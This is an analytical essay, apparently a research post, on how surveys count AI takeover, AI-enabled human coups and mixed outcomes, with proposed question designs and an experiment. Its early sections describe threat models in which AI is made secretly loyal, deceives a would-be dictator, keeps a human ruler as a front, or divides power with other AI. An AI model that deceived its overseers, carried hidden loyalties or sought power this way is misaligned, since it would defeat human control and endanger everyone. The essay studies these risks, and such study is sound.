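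All three leading causes could contribute to a dictatorship steered by AI. Under the rules, the answer is the "most central or decisive" cause, based on a consensus of authoritative sources. If there is no clear consensus, the market resolves as N/A, which cancels the bets. Traders therefore have no reason to include in their prices a future in which a ruler and his AI are equally responsible.

If takeovers were the only possible disasters and every mixed outcome ended in N/A, the invented respondent would put misaligned AI at 62.5% (10/16) and human misuse at 37.5% (6/16). These figures would total 100% but leave out a third of the takeovers she considers possible.

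## Human takeover as a second category, from 2025

Before 2025, forecasters usually treated tyranny as one example within a broader category, as with the surveillance state on the Forecasting Research Institute's list of outcomes. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, which gave forecasters a second kind of takeover to estimate.

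Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that few people had worked on human takeover because those who thought about superhuman AI mostly expected it to be very hard to align. AI takeover therefore seemed more likely to them than human takeover, and they also expected it to be worse. Davidson thinks alignment will most likely turn out to be easy, and said this had made him more interested in human takeover. Optimism about alignment lowers a forecaster's estimate for AI takeover but can raise the estimate for human takeover, because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him.

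### How a coup can lead to a mixed outcome

Someone planning a coup with AI only needs to believe that it obeys him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not assume that anyone has solved alignment. They think people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, but someone the AI has deceived might still try. They write that such coups "might well temporarily succeed" until the AI systems seize power themselves.

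They describe three ways in which AI makes coups easier, and each can produce a mixed outcome. The first is *singular loyalty*, where a leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. Human soldiers could refuse his orders or resist the AI, so replacing them removes a check on both. Davidson told AXRP that a president who wrongly trusted such systems could still stage his coup, and would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover".

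The second is *secret loyalty*. A chief executive orders his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on until loyal systems control military equipment. If one generation developed its own aims and passed those on instead, he might not notice, because he would expect the systems to deceive everyone else. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested that AI loyal to a small group could also make a deal with misaligned AI to divide power between them, and Davidson agreed that this was possible. The human rulers would then have some real power but not full control.

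The third is *exclusive access* to AI that surpasses human experts in strategy, persuasion or weapons design. Such an AI gains influence when a leader follows its advice, even if it controls no weapons. Davidson illustrated this with a short story about the head of a US government AI project who fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he eventually declares himself head of state. The story is about a human coup, but the events could be the same if the adviser wanted those systems in the army for its own reasons.

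AI systems might also need a human ruler for legal reasons. Davidson pointed out that nobody will accept an AI as president, so winning office and then removing the checks on that office could only be a "stepping stone" for AI.

### Davidson's estimates

When Wiblin asked for the chance of a small group seizing control of the United States, Davidson said that any number would be made up, but that he couldn't confidently put it below 1%. Wiblin's own estimate was a fair bit higher than 1%. They had agreed to assume that the alignment problem was largely solved, so these answers give little information about coups with misaligned AI.

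In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, published in July 2025, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Based on existing political trends without AI, he would have said around 2%.

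He repeated the 10% on AXRP in August, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He gave AI takeover roughly the same probability. To explain the figure, he suggested that a coup might depend on two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or a head of state could stage the coup, and "maybe you actually just want to add those up". If each route had a 16% chance, adding them would give 32%, which is correct only if the two routes cannot both succeed. If they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 29%.

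The same caution applies to adding his 10% for a coup to his 10% for AI takeover. Earlier in the interview, he described a president who stages a successful coup and is later replaced by misaligned AI. If he included such cases in both figures, the combined probability is below 20%, and it could be as low as 10% if the two kinds of takeover always occurred together. The coup figure also covers only the United States, although Davidson considers already autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, to be at very large risk. He gave no country for AI takeover, which people usually imagine as worldwide.

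### Does a human coup prevent an AI takeover?

The commenter who suggested that human takeover might be good news relied on a calculation. Suppose a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. Suppose also that 20 of 100 possible futures would end in AI takeover and the other 80 in no takeover. If human coups happen in ten of these futures at random, they replace two AI takeovers and eight futures without a takeover. Together, the ten coups destroy one future's worth of value but save two futures' worth. On these assumptions, coups do more good than harm whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

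Finnveden agreed that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, for two reasons. First, the coup would end the race to build AI within that country, and a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards, because AI must already be very capable before such a coup is possible. Second, the coup would be evidence about the AI itself, which had been capable of taking over a country and had handed the power to the person giving the orders.

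But he rejected the assumption that coups happen at random. Misaligned AI could easily take power for itself during an attempted coup, so the coups that leave a human in charge happen mostly where alignment has gone well and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the ten coups replace only half an AI takeover on average, they still lose the equivalent of one future while saving only half of one.

Another participant doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower. The international race would continue, probably recklessly, since few plotters would seize power to stop it. The AI's obedience during the coup wouldn't prove much either, because a misaligned AI that had found it convenient to take over the United States through a human might keep him in place while it gathered more power. The coup could even be a bad sign about the AI. Almost nobody wants coups, so a country that fails to prevent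 one has probably neglected measures such as better security and alignment audits, which also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

Bayes' theorem shows what the disagreement depends on. Let m be the chance, before the coup, that the AI is misaligned, and k the chance that misaligned AI would leave the human leader in place for now. If aligned AI always hands him the power, then after a coup that leaves him in charge

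P(misaligned) = mk / (mk + 1 − m).

Suppose m is 30%. The chance of misalignment then falls to 4% if k is 10%, but only to 26% if k is 80%. If the country's carelessness means that m was really 50%, a k of 80% leaves a 44% chance of misalignment, so someone who started from 30% should be more worried after the coup than before. Neither side gave numbers for m or k. The argument that AI would keep a useful leader is a reason to think k is high, at least while other countries can still fight back.

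Finnveden accepted that misaligned AI might leave the human leader in place, and said this raised "definitional issues" about which kind of takeover had occurred. If a future in which AI is sure to prevail counts as an AI takeover from the start, his argument holds for the remaining human takeovers. If it counts as a human takeover, AI takeover is still quite likely afterwards. He pointed out that the label doesn't affect how much human coups ultimately reduce the risk of AI takeover. But it changes the probability a forecaster reports for each kind of takeover.

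### "Ever" and "first"

One way to deal with such sequences is to ask whether each kind of takeover will ever happen. Another is to ask which will happen first. Suppose that the 8% the invented respondent gives to mixed outcomes consists entirely of human coups after which AI gains control before 2100. Her answers then depend on the question:

| Question | AI takeover | Human takeover | Neither | Total |
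|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it ever happen by 2100? | 18% | 14% | 76% | 108% |
| Which happens first? | 10% | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| Who is in control in 2100? | 18% | 6% | 76% | 100% |

The "ever" questions count each of these coups twice. Asking which kind of takeover comes first counts them once, but it makes human takeover look like the larger risk. AI is still three times as likely as a human to end up in control, so the ranking would mislead someone who cares about the rest of the century, though it might help someone who wants to know what to guard against next.

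Counting only the takeover that comes first can also make a good policy look harmful. Suppose a new law prevents every coup. The pure human takeovers disappear, and AI still gains control in half of the futures that would have been mixed. The probability that AI takeover comes first rises from 10% to 14%, because no coup precedes it, even though the probability that AI is in control in 2100 falls from 18% to 14%.

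The order of events may be unclear. Davidson told AXRP that when a head of state gradually removes the checks on his power, as in Venezuela, it is hard to say when a coup has happened. It is also hard to date the start of AI's control over a leader who believes he is in charge. It might begin when the AI's eventual victory becomes certain, perhaps on the day of the coup, or when the AI removes him. If both takeovers happen on the day of the coup, a respondent who chooses the earlier date may conclude that neither came first.

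Asking who is in control on a particular date avoids this problem, but the answer depends on the date. Davidson expects the risk of AI-enabled coups to emerge and be resolved within about four years, while a ruler could last for decades before AI displaces him. If all the takeovers in the respondent's forecast begin before 2050, but in half of the mixed futures AI displaces the ruler only after 2050, she would give 14% for AI control and 10% for human control in 2050, and 18% and 6% in 2100.

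### Whether AI has to keep the power

Similar questions arise when people define dangerous AI by what it could do. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Finnveden's at Redwood Research, uses the term "takeover-capable AI" for, roughly, an AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried and nobody else had powerful AI. It could take over by building more powerful AI that it controls, but also by helping its developers seize power or by partnering with an adversary of the United States.

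A commenter objected that this might already include existing AI. A company or hostile state that alone could develop powerful AI would have a huge advantage over everyone else, even if its current systems were unremarkable. The commenter suggested that the AI itself should have a 25% chance of taking over. People could help it, perhaps because it had led them to believe it was helping them, but the AI would have to end up with the power.

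Greenblatt agreed that his definition was problematic and suggested calling AI takeover-capable once plausible interventions in human institutions over the next few months could no longer prevent a takeover. This might be because the AI could take over by itself, or because a group of people could use it to take over almost immediately and then resist any intervention. The second condition still covers cases where the AI obeys the people using it.

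A broad definition is useful for judging when it is too late for governments to act, because a ruler with a loyal robot army could ignore them just as misaligned AI could. But a forecast based on it would not be an estimate of AI takeover. The invented respondent would answer 24% if "takeover" covered everything in Greenblatt's definition, but 18% if AI had to end up with the power. Both figures include dictators steered by AI, so the difference comes entirely from dictators whose AI obeys them.

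### Two figures from one author

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger also gave about an 8% chance that AI "will be used" before long to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it "in other ways". Because of the phrase "in other ways", the two figures don't overlap, so they add up to about 10.6% if they cover the same period.

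The 8% is still broader than human takeover, since it would also include someone using AI to kill everyone with a biological weapon. The blogger also didn't say which estimate covers a dictator steered by AI. This case probably belongs in the 2.6%, because misaligned AI has disempowered the dictator along with everyone else, but a reader who focused on the word "used" might put it in the 8%.

The calculation behind the 2.6% also leaves little room for such a dictator. The blogger multiplied the chances of five things going wrong:

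- people build superintelligent AI agents (90%);
- ordinary training does not align them (30%);
- more sophisticated methods do not align them either (30%);
- people do not shut the AI down after a near miss (40%);
- the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The fourth step assumes a 60% chance that an early, failed attempt by the AI would lead people to shut it down. A ruler who depended on the AI to stay in power would have a strong reason to hide the attempt or explain it away. If that reduced the chance of a shutdown to 20%, the result would be 5.2% instead of 2.6%. The blogger may have allowed for such rulers when choosing the 60%, but the calculation doesn't show this. A forecaster can underestimate the first category by ignoring what happens in the second, even when the two don't overlap.

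### One probability and two budgets

In February 2026, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The question about risk was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

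The question didn't mention AI, so an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that killed everyone would count too. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment was:

- One did not count futures in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they are today were gone.
- Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.
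- A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, and excluded a deliberate handover to successors that shared many of them.
- A fourth found the term hard to define, and asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

None of these comments mentions a dictator. Rule by a dictator with obedient AI might not count as disempowerment on the first reading, because his preferences are human. It might count on the third reading if humanity's values did not survive under him. The 25% may therefore include both human and AI takeover for some respondents and only AI takeover for others.

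The survey did separate the two risks when it asked whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources directed to it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards directing more resources to misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards directing fewer.

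These scores are not evidence that human takeover is more likely. Some respondents said they favoured the most neglected problems, and one thought human takeover would be easier for politicians and the public to understand. The two budgets also overlap. Finnveden gave the example of a government that insists on alignment audits to protect itself against coups, which would also help prevent AI takeover. A respondent who wanted more audits could have asked for more spending on human takeover, on misaligned AI or on both.

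One critic argued that the sample was an echo chamber because the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, and the reading list included memos by prominent members of the group promoting work on human takeover. The critic thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also found the funding question confusing, since some respondents might have asked for more funding for every cause while others assumed a fixed budget and had to give some causes a negative score. For that reason, the critic was not surprised by the slightly negative score for misaligned AI.

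An organiser replied that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had indeed emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But the organiser added that the team had soon started ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and that many respondents had probably thought about the subject beforehand. The organiser also thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data. Comparing answers given before and after the memos appeared would give some indication of the memos' influence, but would not show whether the organisers had invited a representative group.

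No survey from 2026 appears to have asked the same people for the probabilities of both misaligned AI takeover and AI-enabled human takeover. The closest is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, but its category for concentrated power also includes unequal economic benefits. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same definition of that category. It defines misalignment as AI acting against human goals or values, "especially the goals of designers or users", and includes behaviour that people introduced during development.

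If a survey used these definitions, even a pure human takeover could count twice. An AI that is secretly loyal to a chief executive does what its designer wants but acts against the goals of the army that uses it. The executive's coup would therefore fit both misalignment and concentrated power, even though the AI has no aims of its own.

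## How to write a set of outcomes that counts every future once

If respondents count mixed outcomes in their answers about both AI takeover and human takeover, the two answers limit what the total probability of takeover can be. The invented respondent gives 10% to pure AI takeover, 6% to pure human takeover, 8% to mixed outcomes and 76% to neither, so she answers 18% and 14%. Given those answers, the total must lie between 18%, the larger answer, and 32%, their sum, and her actual total is 24%.

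On an exclusive reading she answers 10% and 6%, and the same calculation gives a range of 10% to 16%. Her total is still 24%, which is above the range because neither answer includes her mixed outcomes. The lower limit holds on any reading, since each answer covers only futures in which some takeover happens, but the upper limit fails on the exclusive reading. Someone who has only the published answers can therefore tell that the total is at least as high as the larger answer, but not how much higher it might be.

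New questions can avoid both double counting and omission. At least five designs would count a dictator steered by AI exactly once, though with some of them the results wouldn't show whether the dictator or the AI was in charge.

### Four outcomes on one list

Two statements that are each either true or false can combine in four ways, and exactly one combination must hold. A survey could ask respondents to imagine the world on 1 January 2100 and divide 100% among these outcomes:

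- *AI only:* AI systems with aims their developers did not intend have lasting control over human affairs, and no person or small group holds lasting, unaccountable power gained through AI.
- *Human only:* A person or small group holds such power, and no AI systems with unintended aims have lasting control.
- *Both:* A person or small group holds such power, and AI systems with unintended aims also have lasting control.
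- *Neither:* Any other state of the world.

The list should tell respondents to count a ruler as holding power even if AI systems steer his decisions without his knowledge, or some will put him under "AI only". It should also tell them to count extinction caused by misaligned AI as AI control, or it could end up under "neither", because no human affairs would remain to control. Because the list uses a fixed date, it counts a future in which one takeover follows another only once, while questions about whether each kind of takeover will "ever" happen count it twice.

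No published survey appears to use this list, which applies the definition of a partition. The closest precedent, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), sorts descriptions of risks, not probabilities. It coded 1,480 risks from earlier frameworks as caused by humans, by AI or by "other", and 21% fell under "other". That category includes harm from people and AI interacting, but also descriptions that left the cause unclear, so the figure doesn't measure how many risks were mixed. A survey should keep "both" for futures that clearly fit both statements, and let respondents use a comment to describe any they can't classify.

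### A total first, then its division

A survey can also ask about the total before it mentions any separate outcomes:

- How likely is it that, on 1 January 2100, AI systems with unintended aims, people using AI, or both together will hold lasting control that nobody else can remove?
- Suppose this has happened. Divide 100 points among AI systems alone, people alone, and both together.

Each step has a published precedent, but the "both" option is new. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used one prompt to ask 241 AI models, rather than people, for a total probability and its cause. Each model gave a probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, in the AI Impacts wording, and then chose one primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. Kauk noted in the prompt that the causes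 can interact and asked for the most important driver. The median probability was 10%, and 88% of answers named rogue AI.

The 88% is a share of answers, not of the risk. If everyone on a panel shared the invented respondent's beliefs and counted mixed outcomes as AI takeovers, they would all name AI as the main cause, and human takeover would get 0% even though it makes up a quarter of the total. Malicious use rounded to 0% in Kauk's results, but the models may still assign it a fairly high probability. The definitions also overlap. Rogue AI includes systems that only appear to be under control, and malicious use includes surveillance and censorship, so a dictator steered by AI could fit either.

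Respondents can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by dividing points among the outcomes. The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers used this method, but it asked them to assume a catastrophe rather than estimate how likely one was.

The researcher should multiply each respondent's total probability by that respondent's shares before averaging across respondents. Suppose one respondent gives a total of 40% and assigns three quarters of it to AI alone, while another gives a total of 4% and assigns one quarter of it to AI alone. Their probabilities for AI alone are 30% and 1%, with a mean of 15.5%. Multiplying the mean total, 22%, by the mean share, 50%, gives only 11%.

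### Two questions and their overlap

Researchers who want results they can compare with older surveys could keep the two separate questions and add a third:

- How likely is it that both of these will be true on 1 January 2100?

This design uses the addition rule, which gives the correct total if the invented respondent counts futures that fit both descriptions in each of her first two answers. The wording of those questions must therefore explicitly include such futures. If she leaves mixed outcomes out of those answers but gives them 8% in the third, the rule gives 10 + 6 − 8 = 8%, a third of the true total. The researcher could notice this mistake, because the chance of both takeovers can't be higher than the 6% she gave for human takeover. If she had given pure human takeover 9%, her answers would have looked consistent.

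### What an extra option costs

Adding "both" to a list prevents omission, but it can also raise the total for takeover. Suppose equal shares have a weight of 0.2 in the weighted-average model of partition dependence. On the four-way list, the invented respondent's 10%, 6%, 8% and 76% become 13%, 9.8%, 11.4% and 65.8%. The three kinds of takeover add up to 34.2%, which is 10.2 points too high.

A yes-or-no question about the total would give 29.2%. The totals differ because three of the four options on the list are takeovers, so equal shares would put the total at 75%, while an equal split between yes and no would put it at 50%. If the list had no "both" option and she counted mixed outcomes as AI takeovers, the total would be 32.5%, so the new option itself adds 1.7 points.

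The same calculation shows how the first three designs would distort her answers:

| Outcome | Her belief | Four-way list | Total, then division | Two questions and overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure AI takeover | 10% | 13% | 11.7% | 8% |
| Pure human takeover | 6% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Mixed | 8% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 16.4% |
| Any takeover | 24% | 34.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

Asking for the total first works best here because she settles on it before she sees a list, so the number of options can affect only how she divides it. The overlap question gives the same total but doubles the probability of the mixed outcomes, because that question pulls a small probability toward 50%.

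These figures assume that the pull is equally strong in every question, but nobody has measured it for questions about takeovers. The advantage also disappears for anyone who puts the total above 62.5%, because that estimate is closer to the list's 75% than to 50%, so the list would distort it less.

Naming AI systems, people and "both together" in the question about the total makes respondents less likely to omit mixed outcomes, but the unpacking effect suggests that it may also raise their estimates.

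### A rule for who is really in charge

Some readers need every takeover to have one label, for example because they fund only one kind of work. A survey can then put mixed outcomes under one heading with a tie-breaking rule:

- If AI systems helped a person or small group into power, count the outcome as an AI takeover if, on 1 January 2100, those systems have aims of their own and could remove the ruler against his will. Otherwise count it as a human takeover.

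The condition about aims matters because even an obedient robot army could overthrow its commander if it had a reason to. A rule based only on who could remove whom would classify almost every ruler with an AI army as the victim of an AI takeover.

This wording is new, but it resembles the conditions that a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 report proposed for defining AI takeover.

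If AI could remove the ruler in three quarters of the invented respondent's mixed outcomes, she would answer 16% for AI takeover and 8% for human takeover. The total is right, and another respondent with the same beliefs would divide it the same way. But the answers no longer show that a third of the risk was mixed. The rule is also arbitrary in some cases. If a ruler and his AI have divided power so that neither can remove the other, the outcome counts as a human takeover only by default.

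Someone may also have to decide whether the AI could have removed him. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to judge questions with no clear source for the answer. A council living under such a regime in 2100 might be deceived or afraid. It would be more useful before the survey, when it could classify a dozen sample futures and publish its rulings alongside the questions.

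### Outcomes that name no cause

If the only aim is to count each future once, the outcomes need not mention who is in charge. They can describe what has happened to people by 1 January 2100:

- Humanity is extinct.
- People are alive, but almost nobody has any realistic means, then or later, of changing who or what governs them.
- People are alive, and the previous description does not apply.

A dictatorship belongs in the middle category whether AI steers it or is obedient. The three descriptions are new, but the approach comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose list of mutually exclusive outcomes relied mainly on thresholds for population and wellbeing. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Describing people's situation directly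 removes the need to define AI takeover.

But the middle category would also include a dictatorship that didn't use AI and a world run by kind AI systems that nobody could replace, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to spend money on alignment or on preventing coups. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a portfolio of questions, some easy to settle but of doubtful relevance and others clearly relevant but hard to settle. A survey could follow this advice by defining the total in terms of people's situation and asking about causes only when respondents divide that total.

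### How much a catch-all can hide

An "other" or "neither" option makes any list of outcomes exhaustive, but it tells the reader little if much of the probability falls under that option. A debate among philosophers about the chance of surviving AI shows how hard this is to avoid.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk by listing ways in which humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two stories such AI exists, but either its goals keep it from destroying humanity (alignment) or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

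P(destroyed) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

where each p is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. This condition prevents double counting. If a ban would have worked and the AI would also have been aligned, the future counts once, as a cultural plateau. With a 50% chance for each story, the risk is 6.25%. With 10% for each, it is about 66%.

Cappelen and colleagues use "survival" broadly enough to include futures in which AI systems have political control but leave people considerable autonomy in their personal lives. A future in which AI steers a dictator who mostly leaves his subjects alone would therefore belong to a survival story, although the invented respondent counts it as a mixed catastrophe.

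In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. Humanity might survive among many powerful AI systems whose aims all conflict with ours, because each stops the others from taking control. Nobody has aligned these systems, and people may not be overseeing them. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this as a limiting case of oversight.

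One could add a fifth story defined as "every other way of surviving". Dung accepts that this would make the list logically complete, but argues that nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it. Defining "oversight" broadly enough to cover the omitted case doesn't help either, if the person estimating the probability of oversight never thought of that case.

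He concludes that survival stories give an upper limit on the risk, because adding any forgotten story would lower the estimate. Lists of ways AI could destroy humanity give a lower limit, because adding forgotten ones would raise it. He recommends using both methods, and notes that if the lower limit is above the upper limit, at least one estimate must be wrong.

In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit and agree to add a fifth story about competing AI systems. But they doubt the missing stories matter much. They compare the problem to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

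The comparison works because people have seen many friends miss parties, but nobody has seen how a civilisation survives or succumbs to AI. It seems unsafe to assume that what a list leaves out is unimportant, given that the median for "other scenarios" was high in the 2020 survey and that participants in the fault-tree experiments neglected the catch-all.

On the four-way list, "neither" would include flourishing democracies, human extinction from an engineered pandemic, and perhaps a government whose cabinet signs whatever its AI systems prepare. A respondent who gives "neither" 76% expects no takeover, but she may not expect things to go well. It would help to split "neither" into good and bad outcomes and, before writing the final list, to ask people which futures they have in mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting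 questions for *Conditional Trees*. A smaller round of interviews might be enough to find the futures missing from a list of takeovers.

Dung's lower limit also has to avoid counting mixed outcomes twice. He adds up the ways in which AI could destroy humanity, counting each one only in futures where the earlier ones don't happen. For the invented respondent, the probability of AI takeover is 18%. Human takeover happens in 6 of the remaining 82 futures in every hundred, or 7.3%, so the total is 18% + 82% × 7.3% = 24%. Without the condition, she would add the full 14% for human takeover and get 32%.

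### Objections to a separate option

A "both" option might cover nearly every outcome, because anyone who seizes power through AI relies on systems that may not do exactly what their developers intended, and an AI that takes over will probably have some human help. To limit this, the option should require both lasting control by AI and lasting power for a person. A dictatorship in which an AI assistant flatters the dictator would not qualify, because the assistant does not control the country.

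The "both" option would still be useful if most of the probability ended up under it. Suppose a respondent gave 2% to each pure kind of takeover and 20% to mixed outcomes. If she were instead asked about each kind separately and counted mixed outcomes in both answers, she would give 22% each time. Those answers add up to 44%, although her total is 24%. The more probability she puts on mixed outcomes, the larger the error the option prevents. A tie-breaking question could then divide the mixed outcomes for anyone who needs a single label.

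A total with a three-way division requires only four numbers, which addresses another objection, that detailed questions tire people out. Follow-up questions can go to the respondents who consider mixed outcomes likely enough to matter. The objection has some basis. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, had to redesign an expert survey twice, because asking for every component of a risk took too long and asking for one overall judgement was also too demanding. One commenter on the 2020 survey, who was building scenarios from separate features such as the speed of AI progress, found tens of millions of possible combinations.

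The most practical objection is that funders choose between projects, not between categories of outcome. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* matched each scenario to a field of work and calculated that improving cooperation was only about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. One of the survey's organisers doubted such conclusions, partly because the scenarios overlap and because one kind of work can reduce several risks. He thought comparing specific plans was more useful. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the overall probability.

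If a funder can ask about each plan directly, the separate labels do matter less. But it still matters which outcome the plan is supposed to prevent. Suppose better alignment would halve the invented respondent's 18% for AI takeover. The separate answers suggest a benefit of nine percentage points. But in half of the mixed outcomes, the result of better alignment might be a dictator whose AI now obeys him. Her probabilities would change as follows:

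| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AI takeover | 10% | 5% |
| Pure human takeover | 6% | 10% |
| Mixed | 8% | 4% |
| Any takeover | 24% | 19% |

The chance of any takeover falls by five percentage points, not nine. Separate questions are enough for a funder who cares only about AI takeover, but someone who wants to prevent both kinds needs to ask about the total chance of takeover with and without the plan.

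### An experiment to measure the error

Researchers could randomly assign respondents to different wordings to find out how often they double count or omit mixed outcomes. Without random assignment, it is hard to know what caused a difference in answers. For example, the survey by Kestin and Soares differed from those of AI Impacts in both its respondents and its wording, so either could explain a difference in results.

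Five groups would be enough:

| Group | What respondents see |
|---|---|
| A | Two separate questions, with no mention of mixed outcomes |
| B | The same questions, with an instruction to include mixed outcomes in both |
| C | The same questions, with an instruction to exclude them from both |
| D | The four-way list |
| E | The total, then its division |

Everyone within group B reads the questions the same way, as does everyone within group C, so group A's answers can be compared with theirs. Suppose the mean for AI takeover is 18% in group B, 10% in group C and 16% in group A. If the instructions changed only how people read the question, three quarters of group A read it inclusively, because 16% is three quarters of the way from 10% to 18%. If the means for human takeover are 14%, 6% and 8%, in the same order, only a quarter of group A read that question inclusively. Group A's answers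 then add up to the correct 24%, but they make AI takeover look twice as likely as human takeover, while group B's inclusive answers make it less than a third more likely.

Groups D and E would help measure the pull toward equal shares. In the weighted-average model, the gap between their totals is a quarter of the weight on equal shares, so a gap of five percentage points implies a weight of 0.2. This estimate is rough because the unpacking effect could also contribute to the gap.

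The groups would need to be fairly large because opinions vary so much. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 points among the AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023. With that much variation, about 130 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference would require about 330 per group, or 1,650 in total, fewer than took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

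The means cannot show whether the same people read both questions inclusively. After giving their probabilities, all respondents should therefore classify the same short scenarios:

- An AI with its own aims steers a general who has overthrown the government.
- A cabinet signs whatever its AI systems prepare, although nobody staged a coup.
- A chief executive rules through AI for thirty years, and then the AI replaces him.
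- A dictator rules through AI that obeys him completely.
- AI systems seize power without any human allies.

For each scenario, people in groups A, B and C would say whether they had included it in their answer about AI takeover, human takeover, both or neither. People in groups D and E would choose an option from their list. The scenarios with the obedient AI and the AI without allies are easy, so wrong answers to them would help identify respondents who had misunderstood the task.

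The researchers would also ask everyone how likely mixed outcomes are. These answers, combined with the classifications, would show how far each sum in group A is too high or too low. Averaging these errors would show how wrong the panel's total is. Averaging the absolute errors would show how much confusion there is, even if the errors cancel.

People may not remember which scenarios they included, and might invent an answer when asked. Half of each group could therefore classify the scenarios before giving probabilities. If their probabilities differ from those of the other half, classifying the scenarios changed how they read the questions, and showing respondents a few classified examples might be an easy remedy.

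Language models would be useful for a pilot. Kauk's study took 3,330 queries, and he suggests varying the wording in future tests. He asked each model the same question five times at each of its reasoning settings, and in 28% of these sets the model did not name the same cause every time. A pilot would need to allow for this variation before attributing a change in answers to new wording. Testing models might show which scenarios are ambiguous, but it would be a poor guide to how often people double count. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so some answers may have repeated published estimates. In the earlier tests of consistency, models also made different errors from people.

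Rewarding accuracy is difficult when nobody will know the right answer for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose randomly assigning skilled forecasters to separate teams and asking each team to predict the other's median answer, so that forecasters get feedback within days. Respondents to the scenarios could likewise predict how others will classify the one in which AI steers a general, and the researchers could reward the best predictions immediately. If most respondents expect nearly everyone to agree with them but the classifications are evenly divided, respondents are answering different questions without knowing it.
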